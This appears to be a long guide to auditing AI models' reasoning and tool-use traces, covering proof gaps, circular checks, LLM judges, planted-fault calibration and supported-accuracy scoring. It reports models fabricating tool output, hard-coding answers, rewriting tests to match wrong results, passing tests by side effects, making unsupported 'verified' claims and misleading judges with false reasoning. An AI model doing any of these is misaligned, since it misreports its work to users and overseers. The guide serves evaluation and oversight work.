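In the counting problem, the loop tests every integer from 1 to 1000, so its output means that exactly 401 of them qualify, which is what the problem asks for. If the program is correct, checking every case settles the question as firmly as a proof.

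### Finite checks and proofs

Suppose a problem asks whether *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* ≥ 0, and the trace contains this program.

```python
from sympy import isprime
print(all(isprime(n*n + n + 41) for n in range(40)))
```

```
True
```

> The formula gives a prime every time, so the statement is true.

The program is correct, and all 40 values it checks, from 41 to 1601, are prime. But at *n* = 40 the formula gives 1681, which is 41², so the same program would have printed False with `range(41)`. The output supports the claim that the formula gives a prime for *n* = 0 to 39, but the conclusion in the trace covers every *n*.

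The 40 successes in a row are the 40 smallest cases, not a random sample, and a pattern can hold for small numbers for a reason that later stops applying. Here algebra shows where the pattern stops. Since *n*² + *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1), at *n* = 40 the formula gives 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41 × 41.

A single failure, however, disproves a general claim. If the program had searched further and printed 40, anyone could have confirmed the counterexample by multiplying 41 by itself.

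A finite check can also prove a claim about infinitely many cases if the text first reduces them to finitely many. Take the claim that whenever the limit in the counting problem is a multiple of 15, the count is two fifths of the limit. Testing a thousand such limits doesn't prove it. But whether an integer qualifies depends only on its remainder when divided by 15, so every block of 15 consecutive integers contains the same number of qualifying ones. A program that counts six in one block then completes the proof. The reviewer has to check the claim about remainders by reading it, because the program doesn't test it.

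*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) reproduces a trace that lacks such a sentence. The problem is to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash searched over starting values and found three sets, which begin with 1, 2 and 6 respectively. It concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

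They are the only solutions, and the missing argument is short. If the set begins with *n*, no pair has a product larger than (*n* + 4)(*n* + 5), and no two pairs have products that add up to less than *n*(*n* + 3) + (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2). A solution therefore needs

2*n*² + 6*n* + 2 ≤ *n*² + 9*n* + 20,

which simplifies to (*n* − 6)(*n* + 3) ≤ 0, so *n* is at most 6. With this inequality, a search from 1 to 6 is a complete proof. Without it, a search up to a million is not.

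A solution to a problem that asks for a maximum must show both that the value can be reached and that no larger value can. In another trace that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues reproduce, a chess piece starts in the corner of a 7 × 7 board and moves one square sideways or diagonally, and the problem asks how many squares it can visit without repeating any. o4-mini correctly answered 43. It pointed to a path of 43 squares that a computer search could find, and asserted without proof that no path is longer. But a path of 43 squares proves only that the maximum is at least 43. A longer path is impossible because every move takes the piece to a neighbouring column, so the path alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns contain 21 squares, so the path can use at most 22 squares in the odd columns, for a total of 43.

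| The problem asks for | Sufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A count over a finite range | A test of every case | A test of some cases |
| An example | The example itself, which the reader can check | A message that the program found one |
| Whether a claim holds for every integer | A counterexample, or a finite check with an argument that covers all other cases | Any number of successful cases |
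| A maximum or minimum | A case that reaches it, and a reason why no case does better | The best case from a partial search |
| All solutions | The list, and a reason why none lie outside the search | The list alone |
| An exact value | An exact calculation | Decimals that agree with a guess |

Decimal output can be misleading. The number e raised to the power π√163 has twelve nines in a row after its decimal point, but it is not a whole number. A program using ordinary floating-point arithmetic cannot distinguish it from the nearest whole number.

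### Tool-induced myopia

The two traces come from a study of how an interpreter changes models' reasoning. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call it *tool-induced myopia* when a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute, for example by offering a search where the problem needs a derivation. Using code for a calculation inside a complete derivation does not count as myopia.

To measure the fault, they built a benchmark called PYMATH from four collections of competition problems. GPT-5 judged whether Python would help with each problem and whether Python alone would be enough. They kept the 1,679 problems for which it judged Python helpful but not sufficient, and used 1,000 of them for evaluation and the rest for training. Seven models attempted the evaluation problems with and without an interpreter. There were four measures:

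- final-answer accuracy;
- the miss rate, which is the number of steps in the reference solution that the model's solution lacks, divided by the number of steps in the reference solution;
- the win rate, for which GPT-5 scored both versions' solutions for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic, and chose the better one;
- step accuracy according to a process reward model, a model trained to score each step of a solution.

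The last three cover only problems with correct final answers. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result without the interpreter, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Missing steps (%) | Comparisons won (%) | Step accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0, 28.7 | 45.7, 49.9 | 58.6, 41.4 | 93.0, 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6, 27.0 | 48.1, 49.9 | 54.4, 45.6 | 88.6, 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1, 64.4 | 45.5, 47.6 | 49.0, 50.9 | 73.6, 67.9 |
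| GPT-5 | 67.5, 71.9 | 38.8, 43.8 | 56.0, 44.0 | 57.5, 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3, 25.1 | 54.2, 56.6 | 52.7, 47.3 | 65.0, 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4, 45.7 | 40.2, 40.9 | 54.6, 45.4 | 81.5, 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0, 40.5 | 50.9, 52.8 | 41.3, 58.6 | 77.9, 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8, 43.3 | 46.2, 48.8 | 52.4, 47.6 | 76.7, 71.1 |

Models with an interpreter got more answers right on average, but all seven left out more of the reasoning, as measured by the miss rate. GPT-5 also found more errors of logic, assumption and strategy, and fewer arithmetic errors, in most models' solutions when the models had the interpreter.

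The average differences are small, though, at 2.6 percentage points for missing steps and about 5 for comparisons won. Two models go against the pattern, as o4-mini won slightly more comparisons with the interpreter than without it and Claude Opus 4 won clearly more. These two also gained the most accuracy from the interpreter. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suggest that the averages understate the fault because their filter and measures are imperfect. The small differences could also mean that the interpreter usually does little harm to the reasoning.

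The miss rate penalises complete solutions that take a different approach from the reference solution. For the counting problem, a reference solution might count the multiples of 3, 5 and 15 in separate steps. The loop settles the question but contains none of these steps, so its miss rate would be very high. PYMATH is supposed to exclude problems that code alone can settle, but its filter is imprecise. In a test on 40 problems, two human annotators both agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's decisions that a problem belonged in the benchmark.

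The study also relies heavily on GPT-5, which selected the problems, counted the missing steps and compared the solutions, including its own. If GPT-5 tends to mark down solutions that look like searches, that would produce much of the same pattern. The process reward model is a separate check, but it gave GPT-5, which solved the most problems, the lowest step accuracy of the seven models. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that process reward models judge long solutions poorly.

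For most models, the gap widened as the number of tool calls in a solution rose. This is consistent with reliance on the tool displacing reasoning, but hard problems could also lead to both more calls and weaker arguments. Code length and complexity were not significantly associated with the miss rate.

The most direct evidence comes from reading the solutions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues selected solutions that had a correct answer, lost the comparison against the version without tools, and contained a step that the process reward model flagged. Two of the researchers then read the ten with the highest miss rates for each model and found myopia in 54.3% of them (38 of 70). Because the sample consists of the most suspicious solutions, the figure is a poor estimate of how common the fault is overall. But almost half of these solutions did not have the fault, so the automatic measures alone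 are not enough to reject a trace.

The readers also collected phrases, such as "one numerically finds" and "systematic checks show", that tended to come before a computed result used in place of a derivation. A reviewer can search for these phrases and check the claim that follows each one. A solution without them may still contain such a substitution, because GPT-5 often made one without announcing it.

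Telling the model to treat code results only as hints helped somewhat. GPT-5 picked the resulting solutions over GPT-4.1's ordinary ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

### Correct results that the model ignores

A model can also rely on its tool too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. The model reached 18 by reasoning, and it still answered 18 after its program returned 17. The program was right. Since *x*² = 2*y* + 18 on the curve, the squared distance is *y*² + 2*y* + 18, or (*y* + 1)² + 17, which has a minimum of 17.

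Xu and colleagues had a language model audit more than 32,000 solutions by open models trained to use an interpreter. In between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning contradicted its tool's result. In over half of these contradictions, the model followed its own reasoning. For every combination of four models and four sets of problems, the tool's result had been correct in at least 15% of the wrong solutions.

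The auditing model had the reference answer, which makes the classification easier, but it can still misjudge what a program's output meant. The largest models Xu and colleagues tested have 32 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to larger commercial models.

Their remedy uses the model's confidence in its own code. For a program of *n* tokens, the confidence is

*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

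where *p*ᵢ is the highest probability that the model gave to any candidate for token *i*. If *C* is at least 0.96, the system inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it tells the model to reconsider the code or the reasoning. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points for the eight models tested. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold so low that the model always trusted its tool, accuracy fell, so always believing the output is not the solution either.

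A reviewer rarely has these probabilities, but can compare the final answer with the last relevant output. If they differ, the trace has to include an explanation. Suppose the loop that stops at 999 prints 400, and the model writes that the loop missed 1000, which qualifies, so the answer is 401. This reasoning is sound because the output covers 999 cases and the model's explanation covers the last one. If the model boxes 401 without an explanation, the output contradicts the answer, even though the answer is correct.

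### Circular checks

Many traces end with a program that is supposed to verify the answer. Some of these programs can only succeed:

```python
answer = 401
assert answer == 401
print("Verified:", answer)
```

The `assert` command stops the program if the condition after it is false. Here, the program compares one typed-in 401 with another, so the check always passes. The reviewer can show this by replacing 401 with 467 throughout the program, which will then report that 467 is verified. The check would test the answer if `answer` came from the counting loop and the program compared it with 333 + 200 − 2 × 66, because a mistake in either calculation would then usually stop the program.

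Less obvious versions use the same formula in both the function and its test. If a function returns two fifths of the limit plus one, and the test calculates the expected value the same way, the two will agree for every limit, including those where the formula is wrong.

A test can also pass because of something other than the behavior it is meant to check. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an example from a repair to the Django web framework. The task was to fix a "flush" command, which should send any waiting text to the output immediately. A Qwen model left the command broken and instead made every write flush the output. The official test writes text, gives the flush command, writes again, and then checks whether a flush happened at any point. The writes had caused one, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes just before the flush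 command, the test failed.

In five other cases, Gao examined test scripts that agents had written with stand-ins for parts of the real software. The scripts passed with the agents' faulty repairs and also with the original, unrepaired code. Gao doesn't estimate how often this happens, but the cases suggest that a reviewer can test any check in a trace by running it on a version known to be wrong. For the counting problem, the reviewer can remove the condition about 15, so that the loop returns 467. If the check still passes, it is not evidence for 401.

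### Agents whose own checks passed

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, measured what goes wrong when agents test their own work. Their 17 tasks come from finite element analysis, in which engineers calculate how a structure behaves by dividing it into many small pieces. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two harnesses. The agents could write tests, run them and revise their programs before submitting. Hamdi and colleagues compared the results with those of reference programs the agents had not seen.

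Of the 1,020 attempts, 926 ended with a submission, and 249 of these (27%) were wrong. One harness accepted a submission only if the agent's latest program had finished without an error. Even so, 146 of its 501 submissions were wrong.

Hamdi and colleagues sorted the faults in the checks behind the 249 wrong submissions into six categories. A submission can belong to more than one.

| Fault | Share of wrong submissions | Example |
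|---|---|---|
| The tests leave out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. |
| The tests check only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix and similar properties as confirmation that its method was correct. |
| The tests share an error with the program | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in both. |
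| The agent adjusts the test to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
| The agent changes the program after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna submitted an untested revision that gave a negative accumulated strain. |
| The test allows too large an error | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna's tolerance was larger than the expected displacement, so a result of zero would have passed. |

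The shares are approximate because language models sorted the cases, and the three initial judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249. The shares also cover only wrong submissions, and agents may well have used equally weak tests on programs that happened to be correct.

The two most common faults have close equivalents in mathematics. Suppose a model forgets to exclude the multiples of 15 and tests its loop with a limit of 10. The loop prints 5, which is correct because no multiple of 15 is that small. The model might also check that the count for 1000 is positive and smaller than 1000, which is true of the wrong answer, 467, as well as the right one, 401. Both tests really ran and passed, but neither could have revealed the mistake.

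Being good at writing programs doesn't make a model good at testing them. In a separate experiment without code execution, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones that Hamdi and colleagues had prepared. GPT-6 Astra did best at testing, with 82.6%.

### Independent recomputation

A model's own checks can repeat its mistakes, so the reviewer needs a check from outside the trace. *Independent recomputation* means solving the problem again from its statement, by a method that does not reuse the trace's values. For the counting loop, 333 + 200 − 2 × 66 is a good check because it doesn't step through the integers, so it can't stop one short.

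*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich et al., 2026) automated this for models that train themselves on problems without reference answers. Such a model writes 64 solutions to each problem and treats the most common answer as correct, so if the most common answer is wrong, training makes it even more common. Liao and colleagues therefore added a verifier, a second language model that works as follows.

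1. The verifier receives the problem and one of the solutions. Its instructions are not to assume that the solution is correct, and to calculate the answer from the problem statement if possible.
2. It writes a Python program that prints only the calculated result. The instructions forbid hard-coded values.
3. The system runs the program and compares the result with the solution's answer.
4. If they agree, the solution's answer counts as several votes, five in the best-performing setting. Otherwise, it counts as one.

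This change raised a small mathematics model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 15.8% to 20.8%. When the verifier ran no code, accuracy reached only 18.3%, so execution contributed about half of the gain.

Liao and colleagues used a verifier whose verdicts were right only 73.2% of the time. They found that discarding every solution it failed to confirm worked less well than giving the confirmed ones more votes. Likewise, a reviewer whose recomputation disagrees with a solution should look for the mistake before rejecting the solution, because the recomputation may be wrong.

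Agreement between the verifier and the solution can also be misleading. The verifier may use the solution as a hint about which method to try, which helps a weak verifier with hard problems but can also pass on a wrong method. When Liao and colleagues used a very small model as the verifier, it often ignored its instructions. In one case, it wrote loose reasoning in comments and then the single command `print(1)`, where 1 was the answer it was supposed to check. Average accuracy was lower with this verifier than with none (14.3% against 15.7%). The reviewer therefore has to look for hard-coded values in the recomputation as well as in the trace.

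Even two entirely different methods can rest on the same misreading of the problem. If someone overlooks the words "but not by 15", the loop and the formula (333 + 200 − 66) both give 467. The agreement shows that both calculations are correct, but only for the misread problem.

As with a matching re-run, agreement between the recomputation and the trace is weaker evidence the more often wrong traces also produce it. Suppose 80 of 100 traces have the correct answer, and the recomputation confirms 72 of them. If it repeats the mistake 2% of the time on the other 20, about 0.6% of the confirmed answers are wrong. If it repeats the mistake half the time, about 12% are wrong.

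The reviewer can reduce shared errors by having a person or model recompute the answer with a different method and without seeing the trace. It also helps to restate the problem in full first, including which endpoints count and what it excludes, and to work out a small case that tests the exclusion. With a limit of 15, for example, the count should be 6, not 7.

Hamdi and colleagues tried a similar separation with their agents. One model wrote the program, and another wrote tests from the task description. The tester could run the program but not read its source code, and only the tester could approve a submission. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1's first program matched a known solution to about eleven decimal places. But GPT-6 Astra found two mistakes by testing it with other loads and shapes, and Fable corrected them.

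When Astra wrote the programs and Fable tested them, the estimated probability that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%. Working alone, Astra reached 68.8% and Fable 79.4%, but each had to answer in a single response without running any code, so some of the improvement may come from running and revising the program rather than from having a separate tester. Six of the 85 programs that Fable approved were wrong.

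## Reviewing many traces with automated judges and human samples

A person can take a long time to apply all these checks to a single trace, and an evaluation may produce thousands. The practical solution is to run the quick checks on every trace and the slow ones only on traces that the quick checks leave unresolved.

### The order of review

Ordinary programs should check each trace first, because they take very little compute and return the same result every time. They can match the output blocks to the execution log, re-run the code, look for typed-in answers and compare the final answer with the last printed result. On the counting problem, these checks catch all three faulty solutions that final-answer grading accepted.

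An *LLM judge*, a language model that assesses another model's trace, can then check what requires reading, such as whether the program counts what the problem specifies or whether the text justifies a conclusion about infinitely many cases. Finally, people read some of the flagged traces to find false alarms and some of the unflagged ones to find faults that the automated checks missed.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives a reason for combining methods in this way. Tests and LLM judges both take few resources to run. Tests are fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. LLM judges cover more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are the most reliable, but there are never enough of them.

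Some checks require both searching the logs with a program and interpreting the answer. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a rule that marks a trace as fabricated if the logs contain no tool output but the final answer asserts a result from a tool. Checking the log is simple, but the rule also has to exclude refusals, placeholders and statements of intent. The researchers compared the rule with two LLM judges on 734 traces, but consider the comparison provisional until they have human labels.

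A program's verdict can also be accurate but misleading. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave eight models school word problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a corrupted value. The models often replaced the wrong value without calling the calculator again. This stopped the error from spreading, but a detector that looked for a second call recorded no verification. Reviewers should therefore save both the program's verdict and what it found, such as "one call, output 407, answer 401".

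### What the judge needs to see

The judge should receive the problem, the trace, the execution log and the results of the re-run. With only the trace, no judge can tell an invented 401 from a genuine one, because the text is the same, but the log shows which it is.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how misleading a judge's results can be when it lacks the evidence. The study used a simulated customer-support desk and planted a single fault in copies of correct runs. Four of the six fault types, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters, which saw only the customer's request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the fault-free originals just as often. Mohammadi calls the difference *paired discrimination*:

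Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their fault-free originals flagged)

For these four fault types, Δ was zero. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 fault-free runs. When it saw every step but was asked only about the reply, Δ was 0.69. The judge therefore needs precise instructions as well as the evidence.

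An automated judge may accept a model's account even when it has evidence that contradicts it. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers took 800 runs by web-browsing agents and rewrote the agents' reasoning, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one run, the agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged this a failure. After the researchers rewrote the reasoning so that the agent claimed to have selected 30 March, Gemini judged the run a success.

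Invented progress of this kind made GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V accept 20–30 percentage points more of the failed runs. Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini. These judges had screenshots that contradicted the false claims. A judge with no execution log can't check an invented output block, so it is probably even easier to mislead.

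It helps to put the log in a separate part of the prompt and require the judge to cite a log entry for every result it accepts. When the only question is what the program calculates, the reviewer can leave out the model's prose.

Some checks are better done by a program than by a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell false claims of success from true ones. It used AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a set of customer-service tasks, none of five judge models scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. On AppWorld, where agents work by calling other software, GPT-4o scored 0.394. It scored 0.537 when given a checklist explaining that an agent cannot complete a task that requires changing data if it only reads data. A few lines of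 code could check without error whether an agent only read data.

Judges do much better on narrow questions. In *SynthTools* (2025), a judge received a tool's specification, a call and a response, and decided whether the response was correct. The judge was right in 680 of 698 cases.

### How many flags are real

Even a good judge's flags can be mostly false alarms when few traces are faulty. Suppose 20 of 1,000 traces are faulty, and the judge flags 90% of the faulty traces and 5% of the sound ones. It would then flag 18 faulty traces and 49 sound ones.

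| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are real, or 27%. This share is called *precision*. If π is the share of traces that are faulty, *r* the share of faults that the judge catches and *f* the share of sound traces that it flags, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

If 20% of the traces were faulty instead of 2%, the same judge would have a precision of 82%. A precision measured on a test set with many faults therefore doesn't apply to a batch with few. The 67 flags are still useful, because people can read 67 traces much more easily than 1,000. But reporting that 6.7% of the traces are faulty would overstate the true rate more than threefold.

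### Judges, process reward models and trained verifiers

Because an LLM judge needs no special training, it is easy to set up and to overrate. Mohammadi's best judge caught only 9 of 50 invented promises planted in replies. Eight of those nine were the same sentence, and the judge caught only one of the other 42. Taking a majority vote of three attempts didn't help. Of Mohammadi's faults, an invented promise is the closest to an unsupported conclusion in a mathematical trace, so a reviewer should test separately whether a judge can catch unsupported conclusions.

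It is also safer to use a judge from a different family than the model under review, because a judge may favor its own model's runs. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of runs, each pair containing one run by each model. The judges chose different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of comparisons each judge preferred its own model's run, and in 5% each preferred the other's.

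A process reward model can show the reviewer where to look, because it scores each step. *ScalePRM* (2025) also describes a version that writes out its reasons before each verdict. The usual test is ProcessBench, which asks the model to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or to say that there is none. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains how the test combines accuracy on faulty solutions, *a*, with accuracy on correct ones, *b*:

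F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A model that approves everything has *a* = 0 and scores zero, so it can't do well just by being lenient.

These models depend heavily on the quality of their training labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatically guessed labels had a very low F1, and the best result came from a model with many additional step labels.

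Running code can supply some of these labels. *SCI-PRM* (2026) runs the code in each step and labels the step wrong if the code crashes or times out. It then uses a language model and repeated sampling to judge the reasoning. `print(401)` would pass the execution stage. *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) found that checking steps with code clearly improved verdicts on questions about tables, but the trained models were unreliable on unfamiliar datasets. Step scores can also be misleading, as GPT-5's low score on PYMATH suggests.

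Process reward models that read only the text are also limited in detecting fabrication. They judge whether 401 is the right value at that step, and it is correct even if the model invented it instead of running the code.

A *trajectory verifier* is a model trained to judge whole runs. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained one on a coding agent's runs, using test results to determine which had succeeded. The untrained model caught 51 of 14,704 failed runs. Accuracy rose from 57% to 66% after training on written analyses by a stronger model, and to 78% after reinforcement learning. But 66% of the runs in the test set had succeeded, so a verifier that approved everything would also have been 66% accurate. The share of failures caught is a more informative measure, and the final version caught 64%.

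| Reviewer | Faults caught | Sound runs flagged | Precision if 2% of runs are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B judge, request and reply only (Mohammadi) | 61% | 33% | 4% |
| 14B judge, every step (Mohammadi) | 86% | 0 of 100 | 33–100% |
| 8B judge, every step (Mohammadi) | 99% | 100% | 2% |
| Verifier after training on analyses (Hu and Chong) | 62% | 33% | 4% |
| Verifier after reinforcement learning (Hu and Chong) | 64% | 15% | 8% |

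The last column applies the precision formula to the measured rates. The two studies used different tasks, so the table doesn't show that an untrained judge is better than a trained verifier. The share of faults caught is not enough to evaluate a judge, since the 8B judge caught nearly every fault by flagging nearly every run. The range for the 14B judge is wide because 100 fault-free runs are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. With no false alarms in 100, the true rate could still be 3.6%.

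Hu and Chong's verifier also learned from test results, and a run can pass its tests illegitimately. The Qwen Team found that runs in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Training a verifier to predict test results does not teach it to reject such runs. When the Qwen Team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour during training, the share of tasks solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%.

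### Calibration with planted faults

Published error rates may not apply to a new batch of traces, so the reviewer should measure the judge on similar material. One way is to take traces that people have confirmed as sound, plant a fault in a copy of each, and mix the copies with the originals. For the counting problem, the reviewer could

- delete the log entry for a run, so that nothing supports the output block;
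- change the loop to stop at 999 but leave 401 as its output;
- replace the loop with `print(401)`;
- remove the condition about 15 from the code and carry the resulting 467 through to the answer.

The judge's input must not reveal which traces contain planted faults. The reviewer then calculates the share of planted faults caught for each type. The reviewer also calculates Δ, because a high share may only mean that the judge flags too much. The samples need to be reasonably large, since even if the judge catches 45 of 50 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%.

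With these measurements, the reviewer can estimate the share of faulty traces from the share that the judge flags:

estimated share faulty = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example with 1,000 traces, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. But when faults are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the true rate is 4% instead of 5%, the same 67 flags imply that about 3.1% of traces are faulty.

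Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones, because the rest of the trace still matches the original run. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but its reply still gave the right one, so a judge that read the steps could notice the mismatch. A real agent in the same study gave the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. A model that makes a mistake usually continues as if the mistake were correct, which leaves fewer clues.

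Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid this mismatch by recalculating every step after the planted error. They also check that the wrong step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. They use the method mainly to train process reward models for logical reasoning, and report only preliminary benefits for mathematics. Adeniji and colleagues' corrupted calculator also avoids the mismatch, because the model itself writes everything after the fault.

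The reviewer can plant more realistic faults, but only ones they think of. Natural faults may also be concentrated in hard problems, where the judge is more likely to make mistakes. When people find a natural fault, the reviewer should add it to the calibration set.

### Samples for human review

Human reviewers make mistakes too. Podivilov and colleagues note that grading long coding runs by hand is exhausting and error-prone. In small, informal early experiments, they had the impression that an LLM judge agreed with their annotators at least as often as the annotators agreed with each other, but they draw no firm conclusion and leave a formal study for later. Their annotators were also choosing the better of two runs, which depends more on taste than checking whether a program printed 401. Human reviewers should have the log and the re-run results too, and two of them should read part of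 the sample independently.

If people read 300 randomly chosen traces and find no fault, the fault rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which a sample with no faults would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives *p* ≈ 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so 100 traces without a fault give a bound of about 3%. The 3.6% for Mohammadi's judge comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider. The bound holds only if the sample is random and the readers recognise every fault. If they recognise 80% of faults, the bound rises to about 1.2%.

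The sample of unflagged traces shows whether the judge misses more faults than the calibration suggested. In the example, two faults remain among 933 unflagged traces, and a random sample of 200 would include at least one of them 38% of the time. If the judge caught only 30% of faults, 14 would remain, and the sample would include at least one about 96% of the time. Finding no faults in 200 unflagged traces is therefore good evidence that the judge isn't missing most of them, but it can't confirm that the judge catches 90%.

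To estimate the total number of faults, the reviewer has to treat flagged and unflagged traces separately. Suppose people read all 67 flagged traces and find 18 faults, then read 200 of the 933 unflagged ones and find one. That one fault represents about 4.7 faults (933/200), so the estimate is 22.7 faults in 1,000 traces, or 2.3%. Dividing the 19 faults by the 267 traces read would give 7.1%, which is too high because people read every flagged trace but only about a fifth of the others.

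### An audit of "verified" claims

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, compared coding agents' claims with records of their actions. The researchers gave the agents repair tasks and then blocked progress, for example by making the source files read-only. An agent that finishes a task states whether it has verified the repair. The claim counts as supported if the agent ran a relevant test successfully on the final version of the code.

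In the main experiment, eight models made 5,674 claims of verification. The audit supported 37, contradicted 17 and left 5,620 unresolved. The share of false claims could therefore be anywhere from 0.30% to 99.35%. Dividing 17 by the 54 resolved claims gives 31%, but this estimate is fair only if those 54 resemble the rest. A random sample of 300 claims, all of them resolved, would have estimated the share to within about six percentage points.

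A separate experiment tested whether a reminder makes agents more careful. Qwen3-Coder-30B attempted 102 tasks with each of five blockers, giving 510 runs with the reminder and 510 without. When the tool results showed a lasting obstacle, the reminder listed the evidence and prompted the agent to consider what it could still do. If the agent asked for help, the first phase ended, and the harness removed the obstacle and let the agent continue.

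In the first phase, the reminder cut the number of runs with unsupported claims from 13 to 5 (*p* = 0.035, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the reminder had no effect). Over complete runs, the number rose from 22 to 32, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.156). Chen and colleagues conclude that the data don't show a reduction for the system as a whole.

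The reminder also led more agents to ask for help, so 217 runs continued after the first phase, compared with 83 without it. The later phase added 27 runs with unsupported claims with the reminder and 9 without it, or about 12% and 11% of the continued runs. Because these rates are similar, the reminder may have increased the total mainly by giving more agents a chance to finish and make a claim.

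The verdicts are also uncertain. A single AI assistant, Codex, reviewed the records, and it was not blinded to the overall results. Chen and colleagues did not adjust either *p*-value for multiple comparisons. With counts as low as 13 and 5, a few different verdicts could remove the first-phase difference. A person who doesn't know which runs had the reminder could re-read the 54 runs with unsupported claims and a random sample of those Codex cleared.

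## Scoring and reporting an evaluation

Once each trace has a verdict, the evaluator has to turn the verdicts into a score. Final-answer accuracy doesn't depend on them. The four solutions to the counting problem that end in 401 are all correct, so their final-answer accuracy is 100%, but only one has a trace that supports the answer. Their *supported accuracy*, the share of solutions with both a correct answer and a trace that passes the checks, is 25%.

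### Calculating both scores

Suppose a model attempts 200 problems and answers 150 correctly. Reviewers check the traces of all 150 and find that 12 rely on fabricated output, 9 on hard-coded answers and 6 on output that does not support the claim.

- final-answer accuracy = 150 / 200 = 75%
- supported accuracy = (150 − 12 − 9 − 6) / 200 = 123 / 200 = 61.5%

The subtraction works only if the reviewer counts each faulty trace once, but some traces fail several checks. For example, if a model writes `print(401)` and makes up the output block, the trace has both a hard-coded value and a fabricated output. The reviewer can record such a trace under the first check it fails, which in this case is the check for fabricated output.

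A solution without code can also count as supported. It contains no claims about running code, so the reviewer only has to check that the prose justifies the answer. Rejecting these solutions would make the score partly a measure of how often the model uses its interpreter.

Reviewers may be unable to resolve some traces, for example because a log is missing. If 8 of the 123 apparently sound traces have no log, supported accuracy is between 57.5% and 61.5%, and the evaluator should report that range.

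If there are too many correct answers to check, the reviewers can estimate the score from a random sample:

supported accuracy = final-answer accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers with faulty traces)

In the example, 27 of the 150 correct answers have faulty traces, so the share of all problems with both a correct answer and a sound trace is 0.75 × (1 − 0.18), or 61.5%. A sample of 50 correct answers with 9 faulty traces would give the same estimate, but with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 68%.

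Some evaluations give the model several attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct, a rule called pass@k. For supported accuracy, a single attempt must be both correct and sound. Otherwise, a problem could count as solved because one attempt had the right answer with a fabricated trace and another had a sound trace with a wrong answer.

### When each score is appropriate

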